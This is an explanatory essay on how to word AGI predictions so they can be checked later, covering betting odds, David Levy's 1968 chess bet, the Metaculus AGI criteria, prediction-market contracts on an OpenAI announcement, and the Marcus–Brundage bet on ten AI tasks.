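# Checkable predictions of AGI: definitions, public bets and accountability

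## What makes a prediction of AGI checkable

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches people across most intellectual work, though definitions vary. Researchers, executives and commentators often publicly predict when it will arrive, and people in the field call these predictions timelines. A timeline is checkable if someone uninvolved in the debate could later judge it true or false from public evidence. Most timelines are too loose for that, and making them checkable is mostly a matter of wording, which takes care to get right.

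### Rewriting a vague claim

If someone says in October 2026 that "AGI is a few years away" and a critic challenges her in 2031, she can reply that by a few years she meant ten, that AGI arrived in 2029 and most people failed to recognise it, or that she only meant it was likely. She could give any of these replies honestly, because each is consistent with her original claim.

The first step in making a claim about AGI checkable is to operationalise it, which means replacing the vague word with an observable event. To take an invented example, a forecaster might predict that a single AI system will do twenty office jobs, drawn by lot from a published list, for three months each, and that in at least eighteen of them the employer's ordinary review will rate its work no lower than the median employee's. Plenty of people would deny that such a system was AGI, but her claim would be checkable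 even if they were right about the definition.

The forecaster also needs to set a deadline, because without one she can always say that AGI is still coming. And she needs to give a probability, because "likely" might mean 55% to her and 90% to her listeners, and those odds call for very different preparations.

The remaining parts concern what happens afterwards. A resolution source is the document or statistic that settles the question, here the reviews themselves, published in full. A judge rules where the source leaves room for doubt. (An engineer restarted the system twice in week six. Did the system do the job, or did the engineer do some of it?) And there has to be some consequence for being wrong, which can be money, a public retraction or a bad mark on a record that other people read. Put together, the claim now runs:

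> There is a 60% chance that by 31 December 2030 one AI system will have done twenty office jobs for three months each, with reviews at or above the median employee's in at least eighteen. The jobs will be drawn by lot from the published list. The published reviews will determine the result, and a judge my critics and I have accepted will rule on disputes. If nobody has run the trial by the deadline, the claim counts as false. I will post the result next to my other forecasts, and if the claim is false I will give £500 to a charity my critics choose.

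The sentence about nobody running the trial is easy to forget, but it changes what she is predicting. Her 60% is now the probability that somebody pays for the trial and a machine passes it. Any test that needs an organiser has this problem. A statistic that a government publishes anyway avoids it, but usually measures something less closely related to intelligence.

*Could Gambling Save Science* (Robin Hanson, 1990) proposes a scheme for betting on scientific disputes that has much the same parts. An author carefully words the possible answers, a judging organisation agrees in advance to give a verdict at a stated time, and a bank holds the money until then.

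### Forecasts, wagers and targets

Public commitments about AGI come in three forms, and readers of the news tend to run them together.

A forecast with a probability is the easiest kind of prediction to make, since one person can make it alone and revise it next month. It is also hard to refute. If someone gives an event a 60% chance and it doesn't happen, that doesn't show they were wrong, because events with a 60% chance fail to happen four times in ten. Outsiders need a series of forecasts to judge a forecaster well.

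A bet needs two people who disagree but can agree on wording. Much of its value comes from that agreement, because an opponent with money at risk has read the terms and looked for loopholes. But a bet shows less about what each side believes than a stated probability does.

An organisation's target is a result it says it aims to reach by a certain date. A target can look like a forecast, but the organisation can work to bring the result about, may want an ambitious date to impress investors or recruits, seldom states a probability, and often judges its own success. A company might privately give its target a 30% chance and still think it worth announcing. A missed target is therefore weak evidence that anyone at the company believed something false, unless the company had also said how likely it thought success was.

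### How odds imply a probability

Suppose Anna thinks the office-jobs event will happen by the deadline and Ben doubts it. Anna puts up £100 and Ben puts up £300, and the winner takes the lot. Anna is risking a loss L of £100 for a possible win W of £300. If p is the probability of the event, her average gain is p × W − (1 − p) × L, which is zero when

p = L / (L + W) = 100 / 400 = 25%.

This break-even figure is the bet's implied probability. Ben's side of the bet implies the same probability. He risks £300 to win £100, so he breaks even if the chance of no event is 300/400, or 75%, which leaves a 25% chance of the event.

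Anna and Ben can both sign the bet in good faith. If Anna believes the probability is 40%, she expects to gain £60 on average (0.4 × 300 − 0.6 × 100). If Ben believes it is 10%, he also expects to gain £60 (0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 300). An onlooker can infer only that Anna's probability is probably above 25% and Ben's is probably below it. The 25% threshold is approximate, because years of waiting and dislike of risk also affect which odds people accept.

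The same arithmetic applies to a bet that the economist Ben Moll put together in August 2026. The bet is on whether US real GDP per head will grow by at least 15% within a single year, measured against its prior peak, by the end of 2033. Three people who expect fast growth staked $60,000 against $240,000 from Moll and one partner, according to the terms reprinted by the economics blog Marginal Revolution in *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026). The implied probability is 60/300, or 20%. The bet doesn't show whether the three who expect fast growth think the chance is 25% or 90%.

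### Levy's chess bet

The best-known bet on machine intelligence began at a party in Edinburgh in August 1968. David Levy, the Scottish chess champion, had just beaten John McCarthy, a Stanford professor of artificial intelligence, in a friendly game. McCarthy said that a computer program would beat Levy within ten years. Levy, who had easily beaten a chess program a few weeks earlier, offered to bet £500 that none would. He was then earning £895 a year, he recalled in the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of David Levy* (2006). Their host, Donald Michie, who ran Edinburgh's machine intelligence department, took half of McCarthy's side of the bet.

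Others joined the bet later. Seymour Papert of MIT was so confident that he wanted to bet on five years, but Levy said that would be unfair and accepted £250 on the original ten years. Ed Kozdrowicki, who had helped to write a chess program, bet another £250. Around 1974 Michie doubled his stake to £500, which brought the total to £1,250. He also made a side bet that if Levy lost, it would be to a program Michie had helped to develop, so the bet became partly a target for his own work.

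Levy mentions no odds in his accounts, so these were presumably even-money bets, with an implied probability of 50%. That figure badly understates his confidence, since he remembered being "absolutely certain" of winning.

Levy played the deciding match in Toronto in 1978, at the Canadian National Exhibition. His opponent was Chess 4.7, a program by David Slate and Larry Atkin that ran on a powerful computer in Minneapolis. Levy knew that the program searched only a limited number of moves ahead, so he made quiet moves whose purpose lay beyond that range. He drew the first game after nearly losing it, then won the next two. In the fourth he tried a risky opening to see what would happen, and lost. He returned to his plan in the fifth and won, taking the match 3½ to 1½.

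Levy's chess bet was a handshake agreement with a deadline of the end of August 1978. Nobody wrote down the terms, so a hostile reader could have disputed both the event and the deadline. It was unclear whether "beat" meant winning a match or a single game, and Chess 4.7 had won a game. Levy also placed the match in "August and September" in a letter of February 1979, reproduced on the Chessprogramming wiki's *David Levy* page, so part of it may have fallen after the deadline. The losers seem not to have pressed either point. McCarthy, Michie and Papert paid promptly, but Kozdrowicki never paid and did not respond helpfully to calls and letters. Hanson's paper describes a standard remedy for such problems, in which two people who do not entirely trust each other write the bet down and give their stakes to a third person.

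Levy did appoint a judge for a bet whose outcome was harder to verify. In 1977 he bet the Soviet programmer Vladimir Arlazarov a case of Scotch against a case of vodka over whether a computer could be made to play the endgame of rook and pawn against rook correctly. Judging endgame play takes an expert, unlike seeing who won a match, so the two men named Yuri Averbakh, a renowned endgame specialist, as arbiter. Levy lost the bet about a year later.

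No machine beat Levy in a match at full chess for another decade. He won a second bet, $1,000 over five years, by beating the program Cray Blitz in 1984, and then offered a standing $5,000 prize with *Omni* magazine. Deep Thought, a chess machine from Carnegie Mellon University, won the prize in London in December 1989 by four games to nil, according to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Levy versus Deep Thought 1989*. Levy had predicted that he would lose 4–0, although bookmakers' odds before the match had strongly favoured him, according to the machine's operator.

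The test was clear enough for everybody to see that McCarthy's date was wrong by about eleven years. But it was a much poorer measure of progress towards general intelligence, as McCarthy recognised when he paid. He wrote to Levy that he did not mind losing, because he had expected an *intelligent* program to win, whereas the real progress had come from brute-force programs that examined enormous numbers of positions in a fairly dumb way. If Chess 4.7 had won in Toronto, McCarthy would have collected the money but still been wrong about what he cared about, which was whether an intelligent program would do it.

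Later events supported him on this. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, was a specialised chess computer, according to the Computer History Museum's *Endgame*. AI researchers had liked to call chess the fruit fly of their field, meaning a simple case through which to study intelligence in general. By 1990 Ken Thompson, who had built a champion chess machine, was hoping in his preface to Marsland and Schaeffer's *ComputerChess History* (1990) that Go might serve "where chess has failed". The bettors of 1968 had picked an event that seemed to require intelligence, and nobody at the party could have known that it did not. Anyone who picks a test for AGI today also risks choosing one that a machine can pass without general intelligence.

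### The case for betting

Hanson argued that academics win jobs and grants by telling a good story to other insiders, and that being right years later brings them little reward. He wanted them to "put up or shut up" by attaching at least a token bet to a disputed claim, while somebody kept statistics on who did well. The idea is old; around 1651, chemical physicians shut out of the English medical schools challenged the establishment to divide several hundred patients by lot, treat half each, count the funerals, and stake 300 florins on the result.

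His main example is Alfred Wegener, who published his theory of continental drift in 1915 and died in 1930, when his colleagues still called it impossible. Suppose Wegener could have offered a small bet at 1 to 4, which a body of geologists would judge a century later. He would have been claiming at least a 20% chance that he was right (1/(1 + 4), by the formula above). Ridiculing or ignoring him would not have changed that figure, so his opponents would have had to either accept it, along with what it implied about the value of his research, or bet enough of their own money to lower it.

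Hanson's larger proposal was to let anyone trade such bets in what is now called a prediction market. For example, a bank sells a pair of coupons for $10, one worth $10 if it rains on Monday and the other worth $10 if it does not. If the rain coupon trades at $3.20, the market's temporary consensus is a 32% chance of rain. Hanson suggested that newspapers could print such prices for scientific controversies instead of interviewing the extremists on each side.

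The most important objection for AGI is that betting suits events like horse races, where everyone sees the finish. Hanson replied that any system of reward, including peer review, needs some arbiter of quality, and that most scientific controversies do get settled well enough to pay out a bet. He also allowed judges to give a partial verdict, such as 98% in favour of one answer. But he admitted that nobody had checked how often opinions converge, and he called for historical studies to find out. His argument covers questions on which more evidence eventually brings people to agree, such as whether a machine can do a particular job. It may not cover whether that machine deserves the word "general", and waiting will not settle a bet whose parties mean different things by that word.

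The economist Alex Tabarrok, who writes for Marginal Revolution, made a blunter case in *A bet is a tax on bullshit* (2012), a post prompted by the election forecaster Nate Silver. His *Bets and Beliefs*, published on Marginal Revolution the following July, explained the economics. People who talk nonsense will tend to lose their bets, and the tax should also reduce the supply of nonsense, because someone who expects a challenge to bet will think harder before speaking. Tabarrok granted that a clever bettor can sometimes place offsetting bets so that he cannot lose, in which case his bets are not evidence of his beliefs, but thought this hard to do with an unusual wager that no other market duplicates. He added that the question was empirical as well as theoretical.

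The economist Tyler Cowen feared that a duty to bet would become a tax on ideas in general. Bryan Caplan, another economist and a habitual bettor, quoted that worry in *What Does the Betting Norm Tax?* on Bet On It and conceded a little of it. He wrote that the norm does tax thinking out loud, but only when the speaker refuses to back down after constructive criticism. On that view, people owe a bet only if they keep repeating a confident claim after others have objected.

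Tabarrok returned to his slogan, "a bet is a tax on bullshit", when he wrote about the 2026 growth bet. He said it did not fit because he thought neither side was bullshitting. (He would side with Moll.) A bet between sincere people has less bullshit to discourage, but it can still make them write down exactly where they disagree.

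## Choosing a definition of AGI that can be settled

Two people writing a bet on AGI often find that they disagree about what the term means before they discuss a date. One might mean a system that could do any office job, the other a system that learns as a child does, and neither description includes a test. Any observable event they choose as a test will leave out part of what they mean by AGI, and the one in Levy's chess bet left out most of it. They could instead agree to ask a group of experts in 2035 whether AGI exists, which stays close to the idea but leaves them arguing about who counts as an expert.

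Criteria that are easier to check generally capture less of what people mean by AGI. The definition in OpenAI's Charter, the company's statement of principles, is hard to check. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* quotes it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Many people would accept that as AGI, but before anyone could settle a bet on it, the parties would have to agree on a list of work, how to count "most" of it (by jobs, hours or wages), and how much supervision a highly autonomous system may have.

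### Two forecasting questions

Volunteer forecasters have been predicting AGI for years under two sets of rules written for the same website. The looser set comes from Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, which forecasters now know as the "weakly general AI" question. In its early wording, a single unified software system has to do all of the following:

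- Reliably pass a Turing test, in which judges converse with a hidden person and a hidden machine and try to tell them apart. The test must be of the type that would win the silver prize in the Loebner contest for chatbots.
- Score at least 90% on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, such as Winogrande, whose short sentences take common sense to interpret.
- Reach the 75th percentile of human students (a score of 600 in 2016) on the full mathematics section of an SAT, the American college entrance exam, from about 2015 to 2020. It must work from images of the pages and have had fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data.
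- Learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen and the standard controls, and explore all 24 rooms after the equivalent of less than 100 hours of real-time play.

"Unified" means that the system can, for example, explain its reasoning on an exam problem or report its progress in the game. The rule is meant to exclude a bundle of specialised programs. The question resolves when someone demonstrates such a system, or when its developers state confidently and credibly that it meets the criteria. If people dispute that, the question's author and two AI experts chosen by him decide by majority vote. The answer is then the date when the system and its capabilities first became public, so a vote in 2029 could put the arrival of weakly general AI in 2026.

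Nobody can run the Turing test exactly as written, because the Loebner contest last took place in 2019 and no program ever won the silver prize. The words "of the type" allow someone else to organise the test, but they would have to choose the judges and the length, which matter a great deal. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California, San Diego, reported in 2025 that judges in five-minute text conversations picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time when it was instructed to play a human character. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, both released in September 2026, would plausibly do as well over five minutes, but the result of a longer test with practised judges would be harder to predict.

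The language and mathematics parts now look easy. GPT-4 scored 87.5% on Winogrande and 700 out of 800 on SAT mathematics in 2023, according to OpenAI's technical report, and Astra has since helped to improve a mathematical result on gaps between prime numbers. But the limit of ten SAT exams in the training data is almost impossible to check, because the leading companies do not publish their training data and old SAT papers are widely available online.

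*Montezuma's Revenge* is the least certain part. Early game-playing programs failed at it because the player has to perform long sequences of moves before earning any points. Go-Explore, a specialised program from Uber's AI laboratory, mastered the game, but needed far more than 100 hours of play. Astra is a plausible candidate to pass, given its results on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar games. It has probably also read walkthroughs of the game, and the rules leave open whether that counts as learning it.

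So a frontier model of 2026 might already have all four abilities, yet the question was still open that July. *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, a market on the play-money site Manifold, cited the median forecast for weakly general AI at the time, which was 18 October 2025. That date passed without a resolution. One trader had bet on "no" because of *Montezuma's Revenge* and the rule about a unified system. As with the invented office-jobs trial, forecasters are partly predicting whether anyone will run the test. A laboratory has little to gain from publishing its model's score on a 1984 video game.

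The stricter question asks about the "first general AI system". Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* copies its criteria, which at least some humans must be able to meet, whereas a typical college-educated person should find the weaker list easy. Again one unified system has to do everything:

- Reliably pass a two-hour Turing test in which the participants can exchange text, images and audio files, and the judges have instructions to ask difficult questions that will unmask the machine.
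- Average at least 90% on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, with at least 75% in every subject.
- Solve at least 90% of the interview-level problems in APPS, a programming benchmark, counting only its first answer to each.
- Assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4 racing car, or something equivalent, from human-readable instructions when it has suitable robotic hardware.

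Two hours of hostile questioning is a much harder test than five minutes of chat. Ray Kurzweil and Mitchell Kapor's long-running wager uses a similar test. The machine also has to hide its strengths, since a contestant who knows tax law, Old Norse and organic chemistry will not pass for an ordinary person. Whether a 2026 model could do this is an open question.

The MMLU part has a flaw that its drafters could not have known about. Leading models had reached an average of about 90% by 2024, but *Are We Done with MMLU?* (Gema et al., 2024) found errors in 57% of the virology questions it examined. A system could therefore score below 75% in virology by giving right answers. A corrected answer key would solve the problem, but someone would have to rule that it counts. The best coding models could plausibly pass the APPS part, though its problems have been public since 2021 and may have been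 in the models' training data.

Assembling the model car is the requirement furthest from what frontier models do. Reports of Astra's launch describe work done in software, such as laying out a circuit board or filling in a tax return. Even if a model did every desk job, this question would stay open until the model also assembled the car using robotic hands.

The criteria could also turn out to be too easy. Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* will resolve according to whether its creator would call the system that meets them AGI. The creator worried that a rigid system, unable to create truly new capabilities for itself, might still qualify. Traders gave a 76% chance that the criteria are too weak, but too few took part for this to be a reliable forecast.

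### A panel's verdict

In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute instead asks a panel of experts and experienced forecasters when most of them will agree that AGI exists. The panellists must use a demanding definition, under which AI outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation.

Using a panel of experts avoids relying on a benchmark that could go out of date. Panellists can ignore a lucky demonstration or a leaked exam, and a panel like this in 1997 could easily have said that Deep Blue was not generally intelligent. But the panel must still exist when the question is due to be settled, and the answer may depend on who is on it. The Manifold market on weak AGI also relied on experts' agreement, and one potential bettor rejected the terms because they considered "industry experts" biased.

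The word "every" also makes this definition much stricter than the Charter's "most". If AI surpassed the best lawyers, accountants and programmers but remained worse than a very good literary translator, it would not count as AGI. AI might already have transformed the economy by then, and anyone who used the forecast as a deadline for preparing would be late.

### How far the definition moves the date

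These were the medians in mid-2026:

| Definition | Forecasters | Median date | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakly general AI | About 1,800 volunteers | August 2028 | None |
| First general AI system | About 1,900 volunteers | October 2032 | None |
| Panel agrees that AGI exists | Expert panel | 2050 | It happens before 2100 |
| Panel agrees that AGI exists | Superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records) | 2047 | It happens before 2100 |

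The gap of about four years between the first two rows is the best evidence that wording affects the forecasts. Both sets of forecasts come from volunteers on the same site on the same day in July, and the two groups probably overlap.

The 18-year gap between 2032 and 2050 is harder to interpret, because some of it may be due to differences between the expert panel and the volunteers, who choose which questions to answer and may be keener on AI than most people. Experts and superforecasters were only three years apart when they used the same definition, but neither group is a sample of the volunteers.

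The 2050 figure also leaves out the futures in which the panel never agrees this century. The median expert gave an 80% chance that it would agree before 2100. If one expert held both median views, her probability of agreement by 2050 would be

0.8 × 0.5 = 40%.

Her overall median would fall later than 2050, in the year when her conditional probability reached 0.5 / 0.8, or 62.5%. Medians across many people do not combine exactly like this, so the figures are approximate. The volunteers' forecasts hardly need this correction, because in an August 2025 copy of Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), forecasters put only 1.4% on dates after 2199. Their median was July 2032, with half of the probability between November 2027 and December 2041. That range is far wider than the four-year gap between the two questions, so the definition accounts for only part of the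 uncertainty about the date.

The order of the dates is also surprising, because the 2032 question requires a robot, unlike the expert panel's definition. The volunteers apparently expect a machine that can build a model car long before the panellists expect one that excels at every desk job. A newspaper that reported "AGI by 2032" and "AGI by 2050" as rival predictions would be comparing answers to different questions.

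### Measuring AGI against human abilities

Another way to keep the test close to the idea of AGI is to borrow a test from psychology. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song, Szegedy and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the range and depth of a well-educated adult's mental skills. Its more than thirty authors include Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, and Gary Marcus, a persistent critic of the field, so some of them had reason to read the wording as critically as opponents in a bet would.

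They start from Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which sorts the abilities that human intelligence tests measure into a hierarchy. General intelligence is at the top, broad abilities such as fluid reasoning come below it, and dozens of narrow skills come below those. The definition has ten domains adapted from the broad abilities. A model can earn up to ten percentage points in each, and a total of 100% signifies AGI. The paper gives these scores for two OpenAI models:

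| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

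The zeros for storing memories mean that neither model could keep learning from its experience as an employee does. The total of 57% obscures this failure, and much of the criticism is about how the paper combines the scores. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects that an ordinary average lets a very high score in one domain make up for a very low one in another. A geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, would give GPT-5 zero. *From Checklists to Clusters* (2025) criticises the equal weights and the reliance on a snapshot of performance that may not last. If storing memories counted for 20% of the total and the other nine domains shared the rest equally, GPT-5 would fall from 57% to about 51%.

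These objections matter for betting on a score of 80%, or for extrapolating from scores of 27% and 57% to the year of AGI, but not for the definition itself. The definition requires a score of 100%, which a system reaches only with full marks in every domain, whatever the weighting or kind of average.

A more serious problem for a bet is that the tests leave out physical abilities. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) compares the ten domains with a standard list of sixteen broad human abilities, which includes touch, smell and physical coordination. The definition covers only digital, non-physical intelligence, so a system could score 100% and still be unable to build the Ferrari.

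*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) praises the definition for drawing on a century of test construction and for naming the well-educated adult as its standard of comparison. But it points out that the definition does not settle whether a system qualifies if it performs well only when someone prompts it. A contract should specify this. Someone also has to adapt the human tests to machines and certify the result, and the underlying psychology, despite its long record, does not determine how to do either. Two bettors could use this definition if they named the test version and the examiner in advance and found someone to pay for the examination.

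According to R&D World, Marcus has argued that AGI "might not even be the right goal, at least right now", because specialised systems such as the protein-structure program AlphaFold 3 are more useful.

### Contracts that pay on an announcement

Prediction markets have mostly avoided these problems by taking bets on whether OpenAI will say that it has built AGI. One Polymarket contract pays $1 if "OpenAI or an official representative of the company announces" by 31 December 2026 that OpenAI has created an AGI, according to terms reproduced by Struct, a site that tracks Polymarket trades. Official information from the company is the main source for deciding the outcome, but "a consensus of credible reporting will also be used". In June 2026 traders were paying 12 to 13 cents for the contract.

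Solflare's *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?* lists a similar contract with shorter rules from Kalshi, Polymarket's main rival. For the contract to resolve "yes", OpenAI has to announce that it has attained AGI, and the outcome is "verified from OpenAI". In April the prices implied a 15% chance of an announcement before 2027, 26% before 2028 and 44% before 2030.

An announcement is much easier to check than a two-hour Turing test, but the price of a contract on an announcement reveals little about the technology. Suppose one trader thinks there is an 80% chance that OpenAI will have AGI by December, and a 15% chance that it would announce it if it did. Another thinks there is only a 12% chance of AGI, but that OpenAI would certainly announce it. If neither expects a false announcement, both will value a $1 contract at 12 cents (0.8 × 0.15 = 0.12 for the first trader), although they disagree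 widely about how likely OpenAI is to have AGI.

OpenAI also controls the outcome. It could make the announcement early to help sell a product, or avoid the word for years because of how lawyers and regulators might use it. Anyone who buys the contract is betting on the company's communications policy, which some employees know in advance.

Insider trading on OpenAI's plans is a concern. OpenAI dismissed an employee after investigating the use of confidential information on prediction markets, according to Tech Times' *OpenAI Fires Employee Over Alleged Polymarket Insider Trading* (2026), which drew on reporting by WIRED. The analytics firm Unusual Whales flagged 77 suspicious positions related to OpenAI events, held in 60 accounts. In one case, 13 new accounts bet more than $309,000 in the hours before OpenAI unveiled its web browser. None of the trades Tech Times describes was on AGI, and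 suspicious timing does not prove that the traders were insiders. The Information has reported that companies are rushing to stop staff from betting on confidential information.

Insider trades can make a price more accurate because they bring private knowledge into it, but they do so at the expense of the outsiders on the other side. The AGI contract was probably too small to tempt many insiders, since its total volume in June was about $78,000, among 504 traders. A larger contract would attract more outside opinion, but it would also give an employee more reason to trade on a draft press release or even influence its wording.

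### Brockman's remark about Astra

OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 tested the wording of these contracts. *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Fried, 2026) is a first-hand Axios account of a press briefing by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Brockman said he personally believed that OpenAI had reached AGI, but he left it to users to decide whether Astra qualified. He said "I think it might be about this model" when discussing whether Astra could mark the arrival of AGI, and closed with "Welcome to the AGI era."

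*OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) quotes an exchange with Brockman reported by Frederic Lardinois of *The New Stack*. Brockman called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and said it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". Asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI achieved, he replied that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract (OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft had once depended on it) and described it as a "mission concept or spiritual concept". A few days earlier, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had called AGI "a very poorly defined term" at best, according to a news report carried by Formosa Deportiva, *OpenAI hails new era of artificial general intelligence with Astra model release*.

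Whether Polymarket's contract should have paid depends on whether Brockman announced anything, which is doubtful. He is plainly an official representative, and he was speaking at a company briefing months before the deadline. But he offered a personal belief and a guess about how people would later see the model, and he didn't make a formal declaration when a reporter invited him to. Goldstuck's *AI is now superior to humans* notes that OpenAI's launch page, the primary source, does not declare that Astra is AGI either.

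The clause about credible reporting offers some support for the other side. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*, treated the remark as a claim that AGI was here, but Business Standard stressed that the company had made no formal claim in its launch materials, so the two reports are not a consensus. The rules also do not establish what happens if the press agrees on one answer and OpenAI's documents support another. ClearMarket's *Will OpenAI announce it has achieved AGI before 2027?* had identified this gap months earlier, classing the contract as having several sources and no tie-break. Polymarket settles the contract through a system called UMA, in which a proposed answer stands unless somebody challenges it, and holders of UMA's tokens vote on disputes. On the natural reading the remark was not enough, but a determined holder of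 Yes contracts could have argued that it was. Kalshi's rules leave less room for that argument because they mention neither representatives nor the press.

It is unclear whether there has been a ruling on the remark in either market, let alone a payout. The headline of Benzinga's *Jensen Huang Saya AGI Has Arrived* (2026), published on 7 September, referred to what bettors thought OpenAI would announce before 2027, which suggests that trading was still going on four days after the briefing.

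That headline was about another declaration, by Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia. Roytburg (2026) covered it for *Fortune* in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*. It had no bearing on the contracts, since Huang does not speak for OpenAI. He had said much the same earlier in the year, when his working definition of AGI was an AI agent that creates a briefly popular app worth a billion dollars. According to R&D World, he put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at 0%. A contract that paid when any leading executive declared AGI would have paid on that earlier declaration.

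Better drafting could have prevented most of the argument over Brockman's words. The contract could have required a statement on OpenAI's website, in the company's name, that a named system meets the definition in its Charter. It could also have excluded personal opinions and answers to reporters. Under those terms, nothing Brockman said at the briefing would have counted.

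## Task lists and tests decided by judges

Some people list the abilities they would expect of AGI and let judges they trust decide whether a machine has them, instead of betting on what a company will announce. The outcome depends on who the judges are and how much the terms leave to their judgment.

### Ten tasks by the end of 2027

Gary Marcus made a bet of this kind on 30 December 2024 with Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who had left OpenAI that October after six years there. Marcus and Brundage listed ten tasks in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* If AI systems can do at least eight of them by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. If they can do seven or fewer, Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity that Marcus chooses.

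Brundage is risking $20,000 to win $2,000, so by the break-even formula he needs a probability of

20,000 / (20,000 + 2,000) = 91%.

Marcus's own estimate of the chance could be anywhere below that, and the two men added a note advising readers not to infer his beliefs from the odds.

They also pledged to donate their own sums whoever wins. If Brundage wins, he will still give away $20,000 but will pick the charity, so losing the bet would hurt him less than losing $20,000 outright. The break-even point stays at 91% if both would have given the money anyway, because Brundage is risking control over $20,000 of donations to gain control over another $2,000.

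Forecasters were far less confident than he was. In January 2025, the 54 people who had answered the Metaculus question *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave him a 17% chance of winning.

Marcus had proposed most of the tasks in earlier challenges. He and Brundage left out physical ones, such as cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, so that the bet would not depend on advances in robotics. The remaining ten fall into three levels of difficulty:

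| Level | Task | What outsiders can check | What judges have to decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adult | Follow a new film | Answers about characters and plot | Whether it knows when to laugh |
| Ordinary adult | Read a new novel | Answers about events and motives | How far it goes beyond the literal text |
| Ordinary adult | Write short biographies and obituaries | Whether the facts match the sources | Whether they are engaging |
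| Ordinary adult | Learn a new video game in minutes or hours | Puzzles solved and time taken | What mastering "the basics" means |
| Expert | Write legal briefs | Whether the cited cases exist | Whether the argument is persuasive |
| Expert | Write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code for a non-expert | Length and tests passed | How hard the program should be |
| Best in the world | Write Pulitzer-calibre fiction and non-fiction | How much people helped | Literary merit |
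| Best in the world | Write Oscar-calibre screenplays | How much people helped | Dramatic merit |
| Best in the world | Make Nobel-calibre discoveries | Whether the result holds up | Whether it shifts a paradigm |
| Best in the world | Convert published proofs into symbolic form | Whether proof-checking software accepts them | Whether they match the originals |

A machine that did all six easier tasks would still need to do two from the last group. If it also managed the mathematics, Brundage would need one more success from a prize-worthy book, a prize-worthy screenplay or a Nobel-worthy discovery. If these three were equally likely and independent, each would need a probability of about 55% to give him a 91% chance of at least one (1 − 0.45³ = 0.91). If they tended to succeed or fail together, each probability would need to be higher.

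In a links post copied on a wiki page called *Miles Brundage*, the Astral Codex Ten blogger complained that Brundage had let Marcus off too easily. Marcus's public remarks suggest that modern AI is mostly hype, whereas the bet is about Nobel-level science. The blogger worried that AI might make such a discovery in 2026 but fail to write a Pulitzer-quality book, and that Marcus would then claim victory over the optimists. On a strict count, Brundage could still win if AI failed at both the book and the screenplay, but not if it failed at any other task as well. Each task counts equally, an obituary as much as a Nobel-level discovery, so a single invented case in a legal brief might then lose him the bet.

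### What the judges will have to decide

The ordinary-adult tasks are the easiest to measure. Someone can write questions about a novel and mark the answers, provided the book is too new for reviews of it to be in the model's training data. Current models can process a whole novel at once and very probably pass. In January 2025, Metaculus forecasters gave a 99% chance of this happening before 2030. GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 are encouraging for the video-game task, though those games are smaller and more abstract than most that people buy.

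Questions about films are more open to dispute. One commenter on Marcus and Brundage's announcement described a group who had seen *The Sound of Music* many times and still disagreed about how far it presents the Baroness as a Nazi sympathiser. Marcus replied that the best answer to such a question would be "hard to say", with considerations on each side. He added that he was not a judge, so his reading of the terms does not bind the judges.

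The expert tasks are less precise than they look. A librarian can check whether a cited case exists, but the terms do not specify how many briefs the system must write, and another commenter objected that you can always get one good brief by luck. Courts have repeatedly sanctioned lawyers for filing briefs with cases that a chatbot invented, but those incidents reflect what careless lawyers submit and are poor evidence of what the best system could produce with a citation checker.

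Length is no longer much of an obstacle in the coding task, but professional programs of 10,000 lines nearly always contain bugs. A judge who allowed no bugs would therefore fail nearly every human team too. A commenter pointed out that a compiler is far harder to write than a copy of Substack, and that 10,000 lines hold much more logic in some programming languages than in others.

Judging the two writing tasks is almost entirely a matter of taste, and literary experts often disagree. In 2012 the Pulitzer board could not agree on any of the three finalists and gave no prize for fiction. One commenter suggested mixing machine-written books with prize-winning ones that the judges had never read. The machine would pass if the judges grouped its book with the winners. This is much better than asking a panel whether a book is of Pulitzer calibre, because judges who know that a machine wrote it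 may be prejudiced for or against it.

Scientific discoveries pose a different problem, because judges in early 2028 would have to predict which recent results later scientists will regard as paradigm-shifting. AlphaFold's developers have won a Nobel Prize, but AlphaFold is a specialised program whose success took a great deal of human work, and the bet allows little or none.

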